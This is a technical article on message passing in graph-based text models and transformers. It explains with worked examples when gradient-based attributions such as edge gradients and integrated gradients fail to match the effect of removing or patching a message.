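# Message passing in graph-based text models and what gradient attributions miss

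## How text models pass information between tokens, and what a gradient measures

A neural network that processes text first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The initial vector for *bank* is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or loans. Each layer then updates every token's vector using vectors from other tokens, which makes it specific to the sentence. After several layers, a token's vector can carry information from distant words. A message is one transfer of information from one token to another within one layer. In a graph network, messages travel only along the edges of a graph that a person or program has defined over the text. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, a mechanism called attention computes how much information each token receives from each of the others.

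Of the methods for finding which words or messages a prediction depended on, those based on the gradient take the least computation. The gradient consists of the derivatives of the output with respect to the quantities inside the network, and a single backward pass, the same computation used in training, gives all of them. A gradient attribution turns these derivatives into a score for each word or message. But a derivative describes the effect of a very small change, while asking whether a message matters usually means asking what would happen without it. Removing a message is a large change, and its effect can differ from what the derivative suggests.

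### Two texts turned into graphs

Semantic role labelling is the task of working out who did what to whom. *Encoding Sentences with Graph Convolutional Networks for Semantic Role Labeling* (Marcheggiani and Titov, 2017) introduces a graph network for this task. In the paper's example, *Sequa* is the agent of *makes*, and *engines* is the thing made. A syntactic parser first links each word to the word that governs it, which puts an arc labelled "subj" between *makes* and *Sequa*. The network treats words as nodes and arcs as edges. Information moves both from the governing word to its dependent and back, with separate edge labels for each direction. Each word also has a loop to itself so that its old vector contributes to its new one. Each layer carries information one edge further. Because parsers make mistakes, the network multiplies every message by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed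 from the sender's vector and the edge's direction and label.

The dependency tree shortens the distance between a predicate and its arguments. In the English data, 20% of arguments are more than five tokens from their predicate. That figure falls to 9% if the network can jump across one dependency edge, so the underlying recurrent network, which reads the sentence word by word, doesn't have to carry information as far.

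De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2018), in *Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks*, built a graph from several documents. One of their queries asks for the country of Thorildsplan. Answering it requires two documents, one that describes Thorildsplan as a small park in Stockholm and another that describes Stockholm as the capital of Sweden. The nodes are mentions of the query's subject and of the candidate answers, such as Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Italy. There are four types of edge. Three connect mentions that share a document, match exactly as strings, or refer to the same thing according to an automatic coreference system. The fourth, called a "complement" edge, connects every remaining pair.

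Stockholm is not a country, so under this rule it presumably gets no node. Information about it can still enter the graph through the starting vectors, which come from ELMo, a pretrained language model whose vector for a word depends on the whole sentence around it. The vectors for *Thorildsplan* and for *Sweden* can therefore both contain information about *Stockholm*, and a message between their nodes can combine it. After L layers, information has travelled along paths of up to L + 1 nodes. The model then scores each candidate by its highest-scoring mention.

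In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) used these two models to study which messages a text model needs.

Graph networks for text now often work with a language model. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) lists the usual ways to combine them, including using a language model to write text features for a graph's nodes and using a graph network to encode structure as extra tokens for a language model. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the second approach for question answering in *UniGFM-RAG*. A language model extracts a knowledge graph from a document collection, a graph network passes messages over it to score documents against the query, and the prompt includes both the text and the node vectors of the best documents. In *Towards Improved Sentence Representations using Token Graphs*,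 Mantri, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) put a small graph network on top of a frozen language model. They connect two tokens whenever the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors exceeds a threshold, pass messages over the resulting graph, and pool the tokens into one sentence vector.

Some recent models also still use syntax. *Tree Matching Networks for Natural Language Inference* (2025) applies graph networks to dependency parses to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The topic model in *Does Syntax Matter?* (2026) filters out edges with uninformative dependency labels, then passes information to each word from its remaining syntactic neighbours.

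### The message-passing equations

The general scheme comes from chemistry. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) showed that at least eight existing models differ only in which functions they use to compute messages, update nodes and read out a result. In a slightly simplified version of the form that Schlichtkrull and colleagues use, layer k of a graph network computes

$$m_{u,v}^{(k)} = M(h_u, h_v, r)$$

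$$h_v^{\text{new}} = A(\{ m_{u,v}^{(k)} \text{ for every neighbour } u \text{ of } v \})$$

Here h_u and h_v are the layer's input vectors for the sending node u and the receiving node v, and r is the type of the edge between them. The function M computes the message, and the function A combines all messages that arrive at v, typically by a sum, a mean or a maximum, and produces v's new vector. M and A can differ from layer to layer.

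In the syntactic network, M multiplies the sender's vector by a matrix, adds a bias vector and scales the result by the gate. Each layer has three such matrices: one for edges along the syntactic arc, one for edges against it and one for self-loops. The specific label (subject, object and so on) enters only through the biases. A is a sum followed by a function that sets negative entries to zero. De Cao and colleagues use a different transformation for each edge type and divide the incoming sum by the number of v's neighbours. Because of this division, removing one neighbour's edge to study the model increases the weight of all the other neighbours.

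The graph has one edge from u to v, but the network sends a message along it in every layer, each time with a different vector. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a two-layer network in which an edge into the target node occurs twice in the computation of the target's output. It occurs once in the last layer and once in the first, after which the target's self-loop keeps the information there. Scoring the edge therefore requires some way of combining the two occurrences, which scoring each message separately avoids.

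### Attention as message passing

Transformers fit the same scheme if one takes every pair of tokens to be connected. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, writes the message from token u to token v as

$$m_{u,v} = a_{v,u}\, W_V h_u, \qquad a_{v,u} = \frac{\exp\left(W_Q h_v \cdot W_K h_u\right)}{\sum_{w} \exp\left(W_Q h_v \cdot W_K h_w\right)}$$

Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model takes the dot product of the receiver's query with each sender's key (leaving out a constant scaling factor), and a softmax converts these products into positive attention weights that add up to one. Each message is the sender's value vector multiplied by its attention weight, and the receiver sums the messages. *X-LogSMask* (2026) states as a theorem that a standard transformer encoder layer performs one step of message passing on the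 complete graph.

This weighted sum closely resembles message passing, but the computation around it resembles it less. The denominator contains the keys of all senders, so the message from u depends on tokens other than u and v, which the function M above does not allow. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note the same qualification in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each gate in the syntactic network opens or closes independently of the others, whereas a token in a transformer can take a larger share from one sender only by taking smaller shares from others.

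Most large language models predict text from left to right and also apply a causal mask, so a token can receive messages only from itself and earlier positions, as in the equations in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). The graph is then complete in one direction only. *Engines* can receive messages from *Sequa* but not the reverse, while in the syntax graph information can flow both ways.

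Residual connections in a transformer layer add the incoming messages to the vector the token already has. If every message in a layer were deleted, the token would keep its old vector. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. What one layer adds to it remains available to all later layers unless one of them removes it, so a message sent in layer 3 may have its effect in layer 20. Between attention layers, feedforward layers process each token's vector separately. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes attention as moving information between positions and feedforward layers as working within one.

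Finally, a transformer's routing is learned. With its complement edges, the entity graph of De Cao and colleagues connects every pair of mentions, much as a transformer connects every pair of tokens. The two differ in where the connections' types and strengths come from. In the entity graph, string matching and a coreference system fix the edge types before the network runs. A transformer recomputes its attention weights for each input, in every attention head of every layer, so a pair of tokens exchanges as many messages per layer as there are heads. Graph attention networks fall between the two because they learn weights for the edges of a given graph.

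Elhage and colleagues separate an attention head's computation into two parts, and much of the analysis of gradients relies on this separation. The attention weights mix vectors across tokens, which is routing, and the value and output matrices transform each token's vector on its own, which produces the content. A token's key helps determine how much other tokens read from it, and its value determines what they read. Because the key and value both come from the same hidden vector, a small change to that vector changes both the content of the token's messages and the shares of attention that all competing senders receive. An attribution method may follow both effects, or it may treat the attention weights as constants and follow only the content.

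### Scores from derivatives

In what follows f(x) is a single number that the model outputs for input x, for instance its score for the answer *Sweden*, and x_i is the vector of the i-th word. The gradient ∇f with respect to x_i gives the slope of f in every direction in which x_i could move. Its length measures how sensitive the output is to the word. Gradient × input turns sensitivity into an estimate of contribution by taking the dot product with the word's own vector:

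$$\mathrm{GI}_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f(x)$$

Multiplying x_i by the gradient of f with respect to x_i estimates how much f would fall if x_i shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed at its current value. The estimate is exact for a linear function because its slope is constant.

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, do not rely on the slope at one point. They need a baseline x′, an uninformative reference such as a text of all-zero vectors, and average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

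$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right) d\alpha$$

The score for word i measures how much of the difference between f(x) and f(x′) came through that word as all words moved together from baseline to input. The scores add up to exactly that difference, a property called completeness. Completeness is one form of conservation, the requirement that attributions sum to the quantity they explain. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explains that curved paths also preserve completeness but distribute the total differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, draw the general lesson that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that one has to report the baseline and the path along with the scores.

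Layer-wise relevance propagation also aims at conservation but does not use a baseline. It sends the output score backwards through the network, replacing the ordinary derivative rules with rules that keep the total constant from layer to layer.

For graphs the natural object is the edge. Put a weight ω on each edge, equal to 1 in the unmodified network, so that it multiplies the messages the edge carries. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, define the edge gradient as the derivative with respect to that weight, and distinguish a version in which all layers share one weight from a version with a separate weight per layer:

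$$\mathrm{Grad}(u,v) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega_{u,v}}, \qquad \mathrm{Grad}^{(k)}(u,v) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega_{u,v}^{(k)}}$$

The derivative with respect to an edge's weight measures how fast the output would start to change if one turned the edge down slightly from full strength, either in every layer (the shared derivative) or only in layer k (the layerwise derivative). By the chain rule, the shared derivative is the sum of the layerwise ones, so an edge that helps in one layer and hurts in another can have a shared score close to zero. The layerwise derivative is closely related to gradient × input. If ω multiplies the message m, the derivative at ω = 1 equals m · ∇f with respect to m, which is gradient × input applied to a message instead of a word.

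### Scores from interventions

Occlusion makes the change instead of extrapolating to it. One removes a word or an edge, reruns the model and takes the difference:

$$\mathrm{Occ}_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i}), \qquad \mathrm{Occ}(u,v) = f(G) - f\left(G \setminus (u,v)\right)$$

where x₋ᵢ is the text without word i and G the graph. What would the output be without this? The question sounds unambiguous, but a network has no natural notion of "without". Removing an edge alters the neighbour count in a model that averages, and removing a sender before the softmax makes the remaining attention weights larger. Schlichtkrull and colleagues met this problem by keeping the edge and exchanging its message for a learned constant vector b:

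$$\tilde m_{u,v}^{(k)} = z\, m_{u,v}^{(k)} + (1 - z)\, b^{(k)}, \qquad z \in \{0, 1\}$$

The receiver still gets a message from every neighbour, but when z is 0 the message is the same whatever the sender contains.

Activation patching takes the replacement from a second run. One feeds the model another input, records the value h̃ that some internal component produces, and inserts it into the run on x in place of the component's own value h. The rest of the network then recomputes:

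$$\mathrm{Patch}(h) = f(x) - f\left(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h = \tilde h)\right)$$

The "do" marks an intervention, a value that the experimenter sets. Patching measures how the output would differ if this one component had processed the other input while everything before it had processed x. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with a model whose answer changes from *Italy* to *France* when one activation comes from a different prompt. Researchers also patch in the average activation over many inputs, a vector of zeros, or the activation from a run with added noise. Some instead insert the original activation into the run on the other input to see whether it restores the original answer.

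Each patch costs a forward pass, which becomes expensive when a model has very many components. Attribution patching estimates the result from a derivative instead:

$$\mathrm{AttrPatch}(h) = (h - \tilde h) \cdot \nabla_h f(x)$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. It uses the slope at x to approximate the effect of patching, as gradient × input does for words, so it also depends on that slope staying constant away from x.

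### Scores on words and scores on messages

These formulas all apply to vectors anywhere in the network, but the meaning of a score depends on where the vector is. A score on an input word covers every message the word sends in the first layer, whatever other tokens then pass on from it, and the word's own residual path. A score on a message covers one transfer in one layer. In the syntactic network, the second-layer message from *makes* to *engines* already contains information about *Sequa*, because *makes* received a message from *Sequa* in the first layer. A high score for that message therefore does not show that the word *makes* was important. Important messages may also carry information about *Sequa* even if the word itself has a low score, because the word's score combines all routes to the output (in graph networks, it can be written as a sum over walks), and large contributions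 of opposite sign cancel.

Replacing a token's whole hidden vector during patching changes all the messages the token then sends. To test one message, one has to replace the vector that a single receiver gets and leave the sender's other messages unchanged.

### What counts as missing a message

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computed, or how it "truly arrives at the prediction", as Schlichtkrull and colleagues put it. An explanation can look sensible to a linguist and still be unfaithful, since the model may have relied on something else. Sarpong and Commey caution that gradient attributions in general are not causal effects, and that reading them as such requires assumptions that users rarely state. The causal effect of a message inside a network can be tested directly by replacing the message and running the model again.

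That suggests a working definition. A method misses a message m if it gives m a score s(m) close to zero although removing or replacing m changes the output:

$$|s(m)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{while} \quad \left| f(x) - f\left(x \mid \mathrm{do}(m = \tilde m)\right) \right| \ge \delta$$

with ε small next to the scores of other messages and δ large enough to matter, say enough to move the answer from *Sweden* to *Denmark*. Backpropagation does not skip the message in such a case. By the chain rule the gradient passes through every message that reaches the output. The derivative may be tiny at the particular point where the model operates, for example because a softmax there is saturated, that is, nearly flat. Contributions may have cancelled in a sum. Or the method may have held the attention weights fixed and so discarded the part of the effect that runs through routing. In the saturated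 case the derivative itself is correct, and the mistake lies in reading a slope as the effect of a removal.

The result of an intervention depends on the replacement m̃. A vector of zeros or noise can push the network into states that it never reaches on real text, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to what the message carried. An intervention can also miss a message that the model used. If two messages carry the same information, removing either one alone may change nothing, and Ferrando and colleagues describe cases in which later components compensate for a disabled part. Occlusion then gives the message a near-zero score, so near-zero scores from both a gradient and an occlusion test do not prove that the message was unused.

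## What derivations show for graph networks

For a graph network, one can work out mathematically when a derivative matches the effect of removing a message. The derivation starts from the walks that information can take. A walk is a sequence of nodes with one step per layer, where each step follows an edge or a self-loop. In the syntactic graph, a two-layer network has one walk from *Sequa* to *engines*, through *makes*. A three-layer network has three, because the information can stay for one layer at *Sequa*, *makes* or *engines*.

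### The gradient as a sum over walks

Write h_j^(k) for the vector of node j after layer k and x_u for the input vector of node u, and let the last layer L produce the output f at node v. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u} = \sum_{u = j_0, j_1, \dots, j_L = v} \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{j_{L-1}}^{(L-1)}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{j_2}^{(2)}}{\partial h_{j_1}^{(1)}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{j_1}^{(1)}}{\partial x_{u}}$$

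The sum runs over all walks of L steps from u to v. Each factor describes how the receiver's new vector responds to a small change in the sender's old one in one step. Multiplying the factors gives the response through one walk, and adding the responses through all the walks gives the gradient. He and colleagues base their analysis of edge gradients on this expansion.

There are usually many more walks than nodes. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica point out in *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) that a node counts once for every walk that leads from it, since each walk delivers its own message. In their example, nine neighbours lie within three steps of a central node, but the computation tree for that node's vector has 24 entries.

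### Walks that cancel

Suppose x_u is a single number and the network is linear. Two walks lead from u to v, one through node p with weight +2 and one through node q with weight −2. The output is then f = 2x_u − 2x_u, and its gradient with respect to x_u is zero. When x_u = 1, the output is 0, but cutting the message from p to v changes it to −2, and cutting the message from q to v changes it to +2.

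Integrated gradients also give u a score of zero, because the gradient is zero everywhere along the path from the baseline. Occlusion gives the same score, because deleting u removes both contributions at once. Zero is therefore the correct measure of what removing u would change. The edge gradients of the two messages into v are still +2 and −2, and these effects cancel only when one adds the walks together. Relevance scores for single walks show the two effects separately.

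Exact cancellation is probably rare in a trained model, but partial cancellation can be enough to lower a word's rank. For example, two walks with weights +2 and −1.9 give a word a score of 0.1, which ranks it below a word with a single walk of weight 0.2.

The score of a message is a sum over all walks that use it. Suppose u sends one message to p, and p's vector then reaches the output through two walks with weights +2 and −2. The message from u to p scores zero, and removing it from a linear network doesn't change the output. The later messages on the two walks still score +2 and −2.

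### Why gradients equal occlusion in a linear network

He and colleagues prove that layerwise edge gradients and layerwise occlusion are the same thing in a linear graph network. Their network sums incoming messages and has no bias terms. With the layerwise edge weights ω, the output is a sum over walks from all input nodes:

$$f = \sum_{u} \; \sum_{u = j_0, \dots, j_L = v} \left( \omega_{j_{L-1} j_L}^{(L)} W^{(L)} \cdots \omega_{j_0 j_1}^{(1)} W^{(1)} \right) x_u$$

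where W^(k) is the matrix that turns a sender's vector into a message in layer k. Now pick one layer k. Every walk takes exactly one step in that layer, so it contains exactly one of the layer's edge weights, and contains it once. Grouping the walks by the edge they use in layer k gives

$$f = \sum_{(i,j)} \omega_{ij}^{(k)}\, C^{(k)}(i,j), \qquad C^{(k)}(i,j) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j^{(k)}} \, W^{(k)} \, h_i^{(k-1)}$$

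From right to left, the factors of C are h_i, the vector that earlier layers have assembled at the sender; W^(k), which turns that vector into a message; and the derivative, which covers every walk from the receiver j to the output. None of these factors depends on the edge weights of layer k, so the output changes linearly with each of those weights, with slope C. This slope is the layerwise edge gradient. It also equals the layerwise occlusion score, because lowering the weight from 1 to 0 reduces f by C.

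The scores within one layer add up to f, and removing any set of edges from one layer changes f by exactly the sum of their scores. This may not hold for edges in different layers, because removing one edge of a walk removes the walk's entire contribution. With bias terms, the output is still linear in each weight, so gradient and occlusion still agree, but the scores may no longer add up to f. In a network that averages its messages, like the question-answering model of De Cao and colleagues, gradient and occlusion agree only if the removal doesn't change the divisor.

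The proof also requires a separate weight for each layer. A walk can use the same edge twice, for example by going from *makes* to *engines*, back to *makes* and to *engines* again. If one weight ω controls the edge in all layers, this walk contributes a term ω²c, so even a linear network becomes nonlinear in ω. The term's derivative at ω = 1 is 2c, but removing the edge changes the output by only c.

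### What ReLU changes

Most graph networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, commonly ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU's slope is 1 above zero and 0 below, so when a unit's input is negative, the unit is inactive and no gradient passes through it to the messages it received, however large those messages are.

If a unit with output f receives the messages +1 and −2, their sum is −1, so f = 0 and both messages have an edge gradient of zero. Removing the −2 message raises f to 1, so this is a miss in the sense defined earlier. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also assign zero to both messages, because scaling them by the same factor α gives a sum of −α and the unit stays inactive along the whole path.

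Active units can produce the opposite error. If the messages are +3 and −2, the output is 1 and the edge gradients are 3 and −2. Removing the +3 message lowers the output by only 1, because ReLU turns the remaining −2 into 0, so the gradient overstates the effect threefold.

To recover something like the linear result, He and colleagues assume, following earlier theoretical work, that every ReLU unit is active with the same probability ρ, independently of the others. The expected derivative of one step is then ρW instead of W. A walk through L layers passes L − 1 ReLUs, because the last layer has none, so its contribution averaged over activation patterns is ρ^(L−1) times its contribution in the linear network. The paper prints the exponent as L, but this doesn't affect comparisons between edges.

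However, an explanation of one prediction concerns one activation pattern. Whether a unit is active depends on the messages it receives, as the example with +1 and −2 shows, and the independence assumption rules out this dependence. The assumption gives a reason to expect gradients and occlusion to agree over many edges and inputs, but it does not guarantee that they agree for any particular message.

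The experiments in the same paper fit this reading. He and colleagues trained three kinds of ReLU network, with one to five layers, on eight datasets, including Graph-SST2, which consists of sentences turned into graphs. They used cosine similarity to compare each method's layerwise scores with layerwise occlusion, and report that the results support the link between gradients and occlusion. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the edges with large scores, so a few missed messages would barely lower it.

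They also varied the edge weights between 1 and 0 and checked whether the gradients changed sign. Few did in tasks that classify single nodes, but almost all did in tasks that classify whole graphs, which include the sentence data. A gradient that changes sign as the weight falls is a poor guide to what happens when the weight reaches 0.

### Three gates in a row

Products of gates cause a different difficulty, and a small example is enough to show it. Put a gate on one edge in each of three layers: z₁ at the bottom, z₂ in the middle and z₃ at the top. Let

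$$f = a\,z_3 + b\,z_1 z_2 z_3, \qquad a = 1,\; b = 3$$

The long walk crosses all three edges and contributes 3. The short walk contributes 1. It starts at the node that sends the top message, stays there through the lower layers, where the self-loops have no gates, and crosses only the top edge. With all gates at 1, the output is 4.

Closing the bottom gate leaves only the short contribution, so the output falls by 3. Closing the middle gate has the same effect. Closing the top gate removes everything, a fall of 4. The derivatives at z₁ = z₂ = z₃ = 1 are

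$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_1} = b z_2 z_3 = 3, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_2} = b z_1 z_3 = 3, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_3} = a + b z_1 z_2 = 4$$

They agree with the removals because f is a straight line in each gate when the other two stay fixed. Integrated gradients instead set all three gates to a common value α and average the derivatives as α rises from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 b\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \frac{b}{3} = 1, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_3 = \int_0^1 (a + b\alpha^2)\, d\alpha = a + \frac{b}{3} = 2$$

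| Edge | Fall in output when removed | Edge gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Middle | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Top | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 4 |

The integrated gradients add up to the output, as completeness requires. The removal effects add up to 10 because they count the full value of the long walk once for each of the three edges.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied integrated gradients to graph networks by multiplying each message by a number and moving that number between 0 and 1. They argue that partially open gates in upper layers reduce the gradient that reaches lower layers, so information that travels through many edges looks less important than it is. In the example, the derivative at the bottom edge is 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75 when all gates are half open, compared with 3 when they are fully open. They use this to explain why integrated gradients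 scored the bottom layer of the question-answering model lowest, even though removing that layer did the most damage.

The arithmetic supports them, with the refinement that the bias against lower layers comes from comparing walks that cross different numbers of gates. Half-open lower gates weaken the top edge's part in the long walk just as much, since b z₁z₂ is also 0.75 at the halfway point. All three edges get a score of 1 from the long walk. The top edge scores higher overall because it also gets the short walk's full value of 1, as that walk crosses no other gate. In a linear network, integrated gradients divide a walk's contribution equally among the gates it crosses. If the self-loops had gates too, every walk would cross the same number of gates, so all scores would shrink by the same factor and rank the edges as the removals do.

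Opening the gates of one layer at a time, with the other layers fully open, gives 3, 3 and 4 again. The error therefore comes from moving all gates together and splitting the credit for their product, and it doesn't affect every gradient. Splitting the credit is reasonable if the scores have to add up to 4, because the long walk's contribution of 3 must then be divided among its edges. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, also gives 1, 1 and 2. It is a mistake, however, to read these scores as the effects of removing edges.

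The joint path even has an advantage when two messages are redundant. Let

$$f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z_1 - z_2)$$

With both gates open, f = 1 and the ReLU is inactive, so the edge gradients are zero. Closing either gate alone leaves f at 1, but closing both lowers it to 0. Integrated gradients give each gate a score of ½ because the ReLU is active for the first half of the path. In this example, integrated gradients detect two messages that edge gradients and single removals both miss.

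A second derivative can show which edges work together, which none of these scores does. In the three-gate example, the mixed derivative of f with respect to z₁ and z₃ is b z₂ = 3, whereas it would be zero if the two edges only contributed separate terms. Di Giovanni, Rusch and colleagues (2023), in *How does over-squashing affect the power of GNNs?*, use second derivatives in this way for pairs of nodes. If the output has the form φ₀(x_v) + φ₁(x_u), the mixed derivative is zero and the network has not combined the two inputs. Combining them requires some node to receive information from both, so two nodes r steps apart need at least r/2 layers. A list of first-order scores leaves out this interaction in questions that depend on joining two facts, like the one about Thorildsplan.

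### Small derivatives between distant nodes

A separate line of research has studied derivatives in graph networks to find out how well information travels, not to explain predictions. Its subject is over-squashing. The neighbourhood that a node draws on can grow exponentially with the number of layers, while the vectors that have to carry all its information keep the same size. Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, proposed measuring the effect by the derivative of one node's final vector with respect to another node's input. For nodes r steps apart in a network of r layers, and with a single number at each node, they prove

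$$\left| \frac{\partial h_v^{(r)}}{\partial x_u} \right| \le c^{\,r} \left( \hat A^{\,r} \right)_{vu}$$

Here c is the product of the steepest slopes that the message function and the update function can have. The matrix Â contains the graph's edges, including self-loops, each scaled down according to the number of neighbours at its two ends. To get the entry of Â^r for v and u, multiply the edge weights along each walk of r steps from u to v, then add up the products. The bound treats every factor in this sum over walks as positive and as large as possible. The true derivative can be much smaller because terms with opposite signs can cancel. In a binary tree, by the paper's calculation, the matrix entry falls by a factor of three with each additional step.

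Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, extended the bound to vectors and to any number of layers m:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_v^{(m)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}} \right\|_{1} \le (c_\sigma\, w\, p)^m \left( S^m \right)_{vu}$$

The first factor depends on the model, through the steepest slope c_σ of the nonlinearity, the largest weight w and the vector size p. The second depends on the graph through S, which combines each node's own vector with those of its neighbours. In a standard graph convolutional network of r layers, the graph factor for two nodes r steps apart on opposite sides of a ring is 2^−(r−1), or 1/512 at ten steps. Larger vectors raise the bound, but they do so for all pairs of nodes.

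A small derivative of this kind can be a correct attribution. The clearest case is a network with fewer layers than there are steps between two nodes. The matrix entry for those nodes is then exactly zero, and a score of zero is correct because, as *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) restates, the nodes cannot interact.

With enough layers, the answer follows from the fact that the bound holds for every input and not just for the current one. Replacing x_u by any other value x̃_u, and adding up the derivative along the way, gives

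$$\left| h_v^{(r)}(x_u) - h_v^{(r)}(\tilde x_u) \right| \le c^{\,r} \left( \hat A^{\,r} \right)_{vu} \left| x_u - \tilde x_u \right|$$

If the right-hand side is small, even completely replacing the word's vector has little effect on v, so a small gradient attribution is correct. An inactive ReLU, however, has a slope of zero at the current input but 1 on the other side of the threshold, so no small bound applies and removing the word can matter. A small derivative alone does not distinguish the two cases. The bound can distinguish them only when it is tight enough, and with large trained weights c^r may be too large for that.

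Results on a transfer task also suggest that the information actually fails to arrive. Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues gave one node a label and all others the same constant vector, then trained networks to reproduce the label at a node r steps away. As r grew, accuracy eventually fell to chance, soonest on the graph with the smallest graph factor and latest on the one with the largest. A general training problem is an unlikely explanation, because the same architecture could solve the task perfectly on one graph and fail on another.

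Their bound assumes that a node weighs all its neighbours equally, apart from an adjustment for their number, so it does not cover networks with attention or gates. In their experiments, a graph attention network was slightly more robust but still failed the transfer task. They also note that the final readout can amplify a faint difference, so how small a derivative must be to count as negligible depends on the readout. *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) therefore uses a relative measure, which divides v's sensitivity to u by v's sensitivity to all nodes together. By this measure, a derivative that looks negligible in absolute terms may be large if the total is also small.

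A large derivative does not guarantee that information arrives intact. *gLSTM* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes low sensitivity from limited storage. In its test, a central node receives a key and a value from each of its neighbours in the first layer, and learns which key to look up only in the second. Because there are only two layers, the derivatives don't shrink much, but with enough neighbours the central node's vector can no longer hold all the pairs. Each input can still affect that vector even when the model cannot recover the value it needs.

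Low sensitivity to distant nodes may also be harmless. *Position* (Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer, 2026) tested three methods that add or remove edges to relieve over-squashing and found no consistent gain in accuracy. One of its datasets, Roman-Empire, is a graph of the words in a Wikipedia article, linked by word order and syntax. A plain graph convolutional network reached 41.5% accuracy on it with two layers and 27.3% with four. The three methods scored between 40.9% and 41.9% with two layers, and with four layers none did better than the plain network. If a word's label depends mostly on its close neighbours, a faithful attribution should give distant words scores near zero.

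Distance works differently in a left-to-right transformer, where every token is one step away from all later ones. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) consider a 28-layer model and count 28 routes to the final position from the token just before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. They note that if the attention weights stayed fixed, a token's influence would again be a sum over routes, with each route contributing the product of its weights. But changing a token also changes the attention weights along the routes.

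## What derivations show for attention

The product rule splits the gradient of an attention head into a content term, which runs through the values, and a routing term, which runs through the queries and keys. The content term behaves much like the edge gradient of a graph network. The routing term passes through the softmax, which can shrink it to nearly zero.

### A saturated softmax

Take one token that reads from two senders. Suppose the first sender's value would raise the output, the score for *Sweden*, by 1 if it received all the attention, and the second sender's value has no effect on the output. The output then equals the first sender's attention weight a. With only two scores, s₁ and s₂, the softmax depends on nothing but the gap d = s₁ − s₂:

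$$a = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-d)}, \qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial d} = a(1 - a)$$

At a gap of 8, the weight on the first sender is 0.9997 and its slope with respect to the gap is 0.000335. If replacing the token's query with one from another prompt moves the gap to −8, the weight drops to 0.0003, a fall of 0.9993. Attribution patching estimates this fall by multiplying the change in the gap by the slope at the starting point, which gives 16 × 0.000335 = 0.0054, about 186 times too small.

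The softmax is saturated here, so the gradient misses the query's effect on routing but still measures the contribution of the message's content. Gradient × input for the first sender's message is 0.9997, which is exactly how much the output would fall if one deleted the message after the softmax.

The example also applies to more than two keys. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that changing a single key always reduces the softmax to this S-shaped curve. If C is the sum of exp(s_w) over all the other senders w, the weight of sender u is 1/(1 + exp(−(s_u − log C))), so log C replaces the second score. A new query changes all the scores at once, but the softmax is just as flat when one weight is close to 1.

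A gradient attribution near zero can also be correct, as when moving the gap from 8 to 12 raises the weight by only 0.0003. Kramár and colleagues trace the false negatives to cases where the original attention score lies in a flat region and the replacement lies outside it.

Gradients can also overestimate an effect. If both scores are 8, the weight is 0.5 and the slope is at its maximum of 0.25. Setting the first score to 0 lowers the weight by 0.4997, but the first-order estimate of the fall is 8 × 0.25 = 2, which is four times the true fall and more than the entire original weight. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, identify high but similar scores as a case where linear approximations of the softmax fail.

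The same flatness affects training, since an attention weight near 0 or 1 passes almost no gradient back to its query and key. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) proposes multiplying the softmax output by its input to keep that gradient from vanishing. This changes the model, so it doesn't help explain an existing one.

### Integrating the slope

For integrated gradients, let the query move in a straight line from the replacement to the original, so that the gap is −8 + 16α as α goes from 0 to 1. Then

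$$\int_0^1 16\, a(1-a)\, d\alpha = a(8) - a(-8) = 0.9993$$

The integral recovers the entire change. About 76% of it comes from the quarter of the path where the gap lies between −2 and 2, and almost none from the two ends. A crude sum over only five evenly spaced points gives 1.05.

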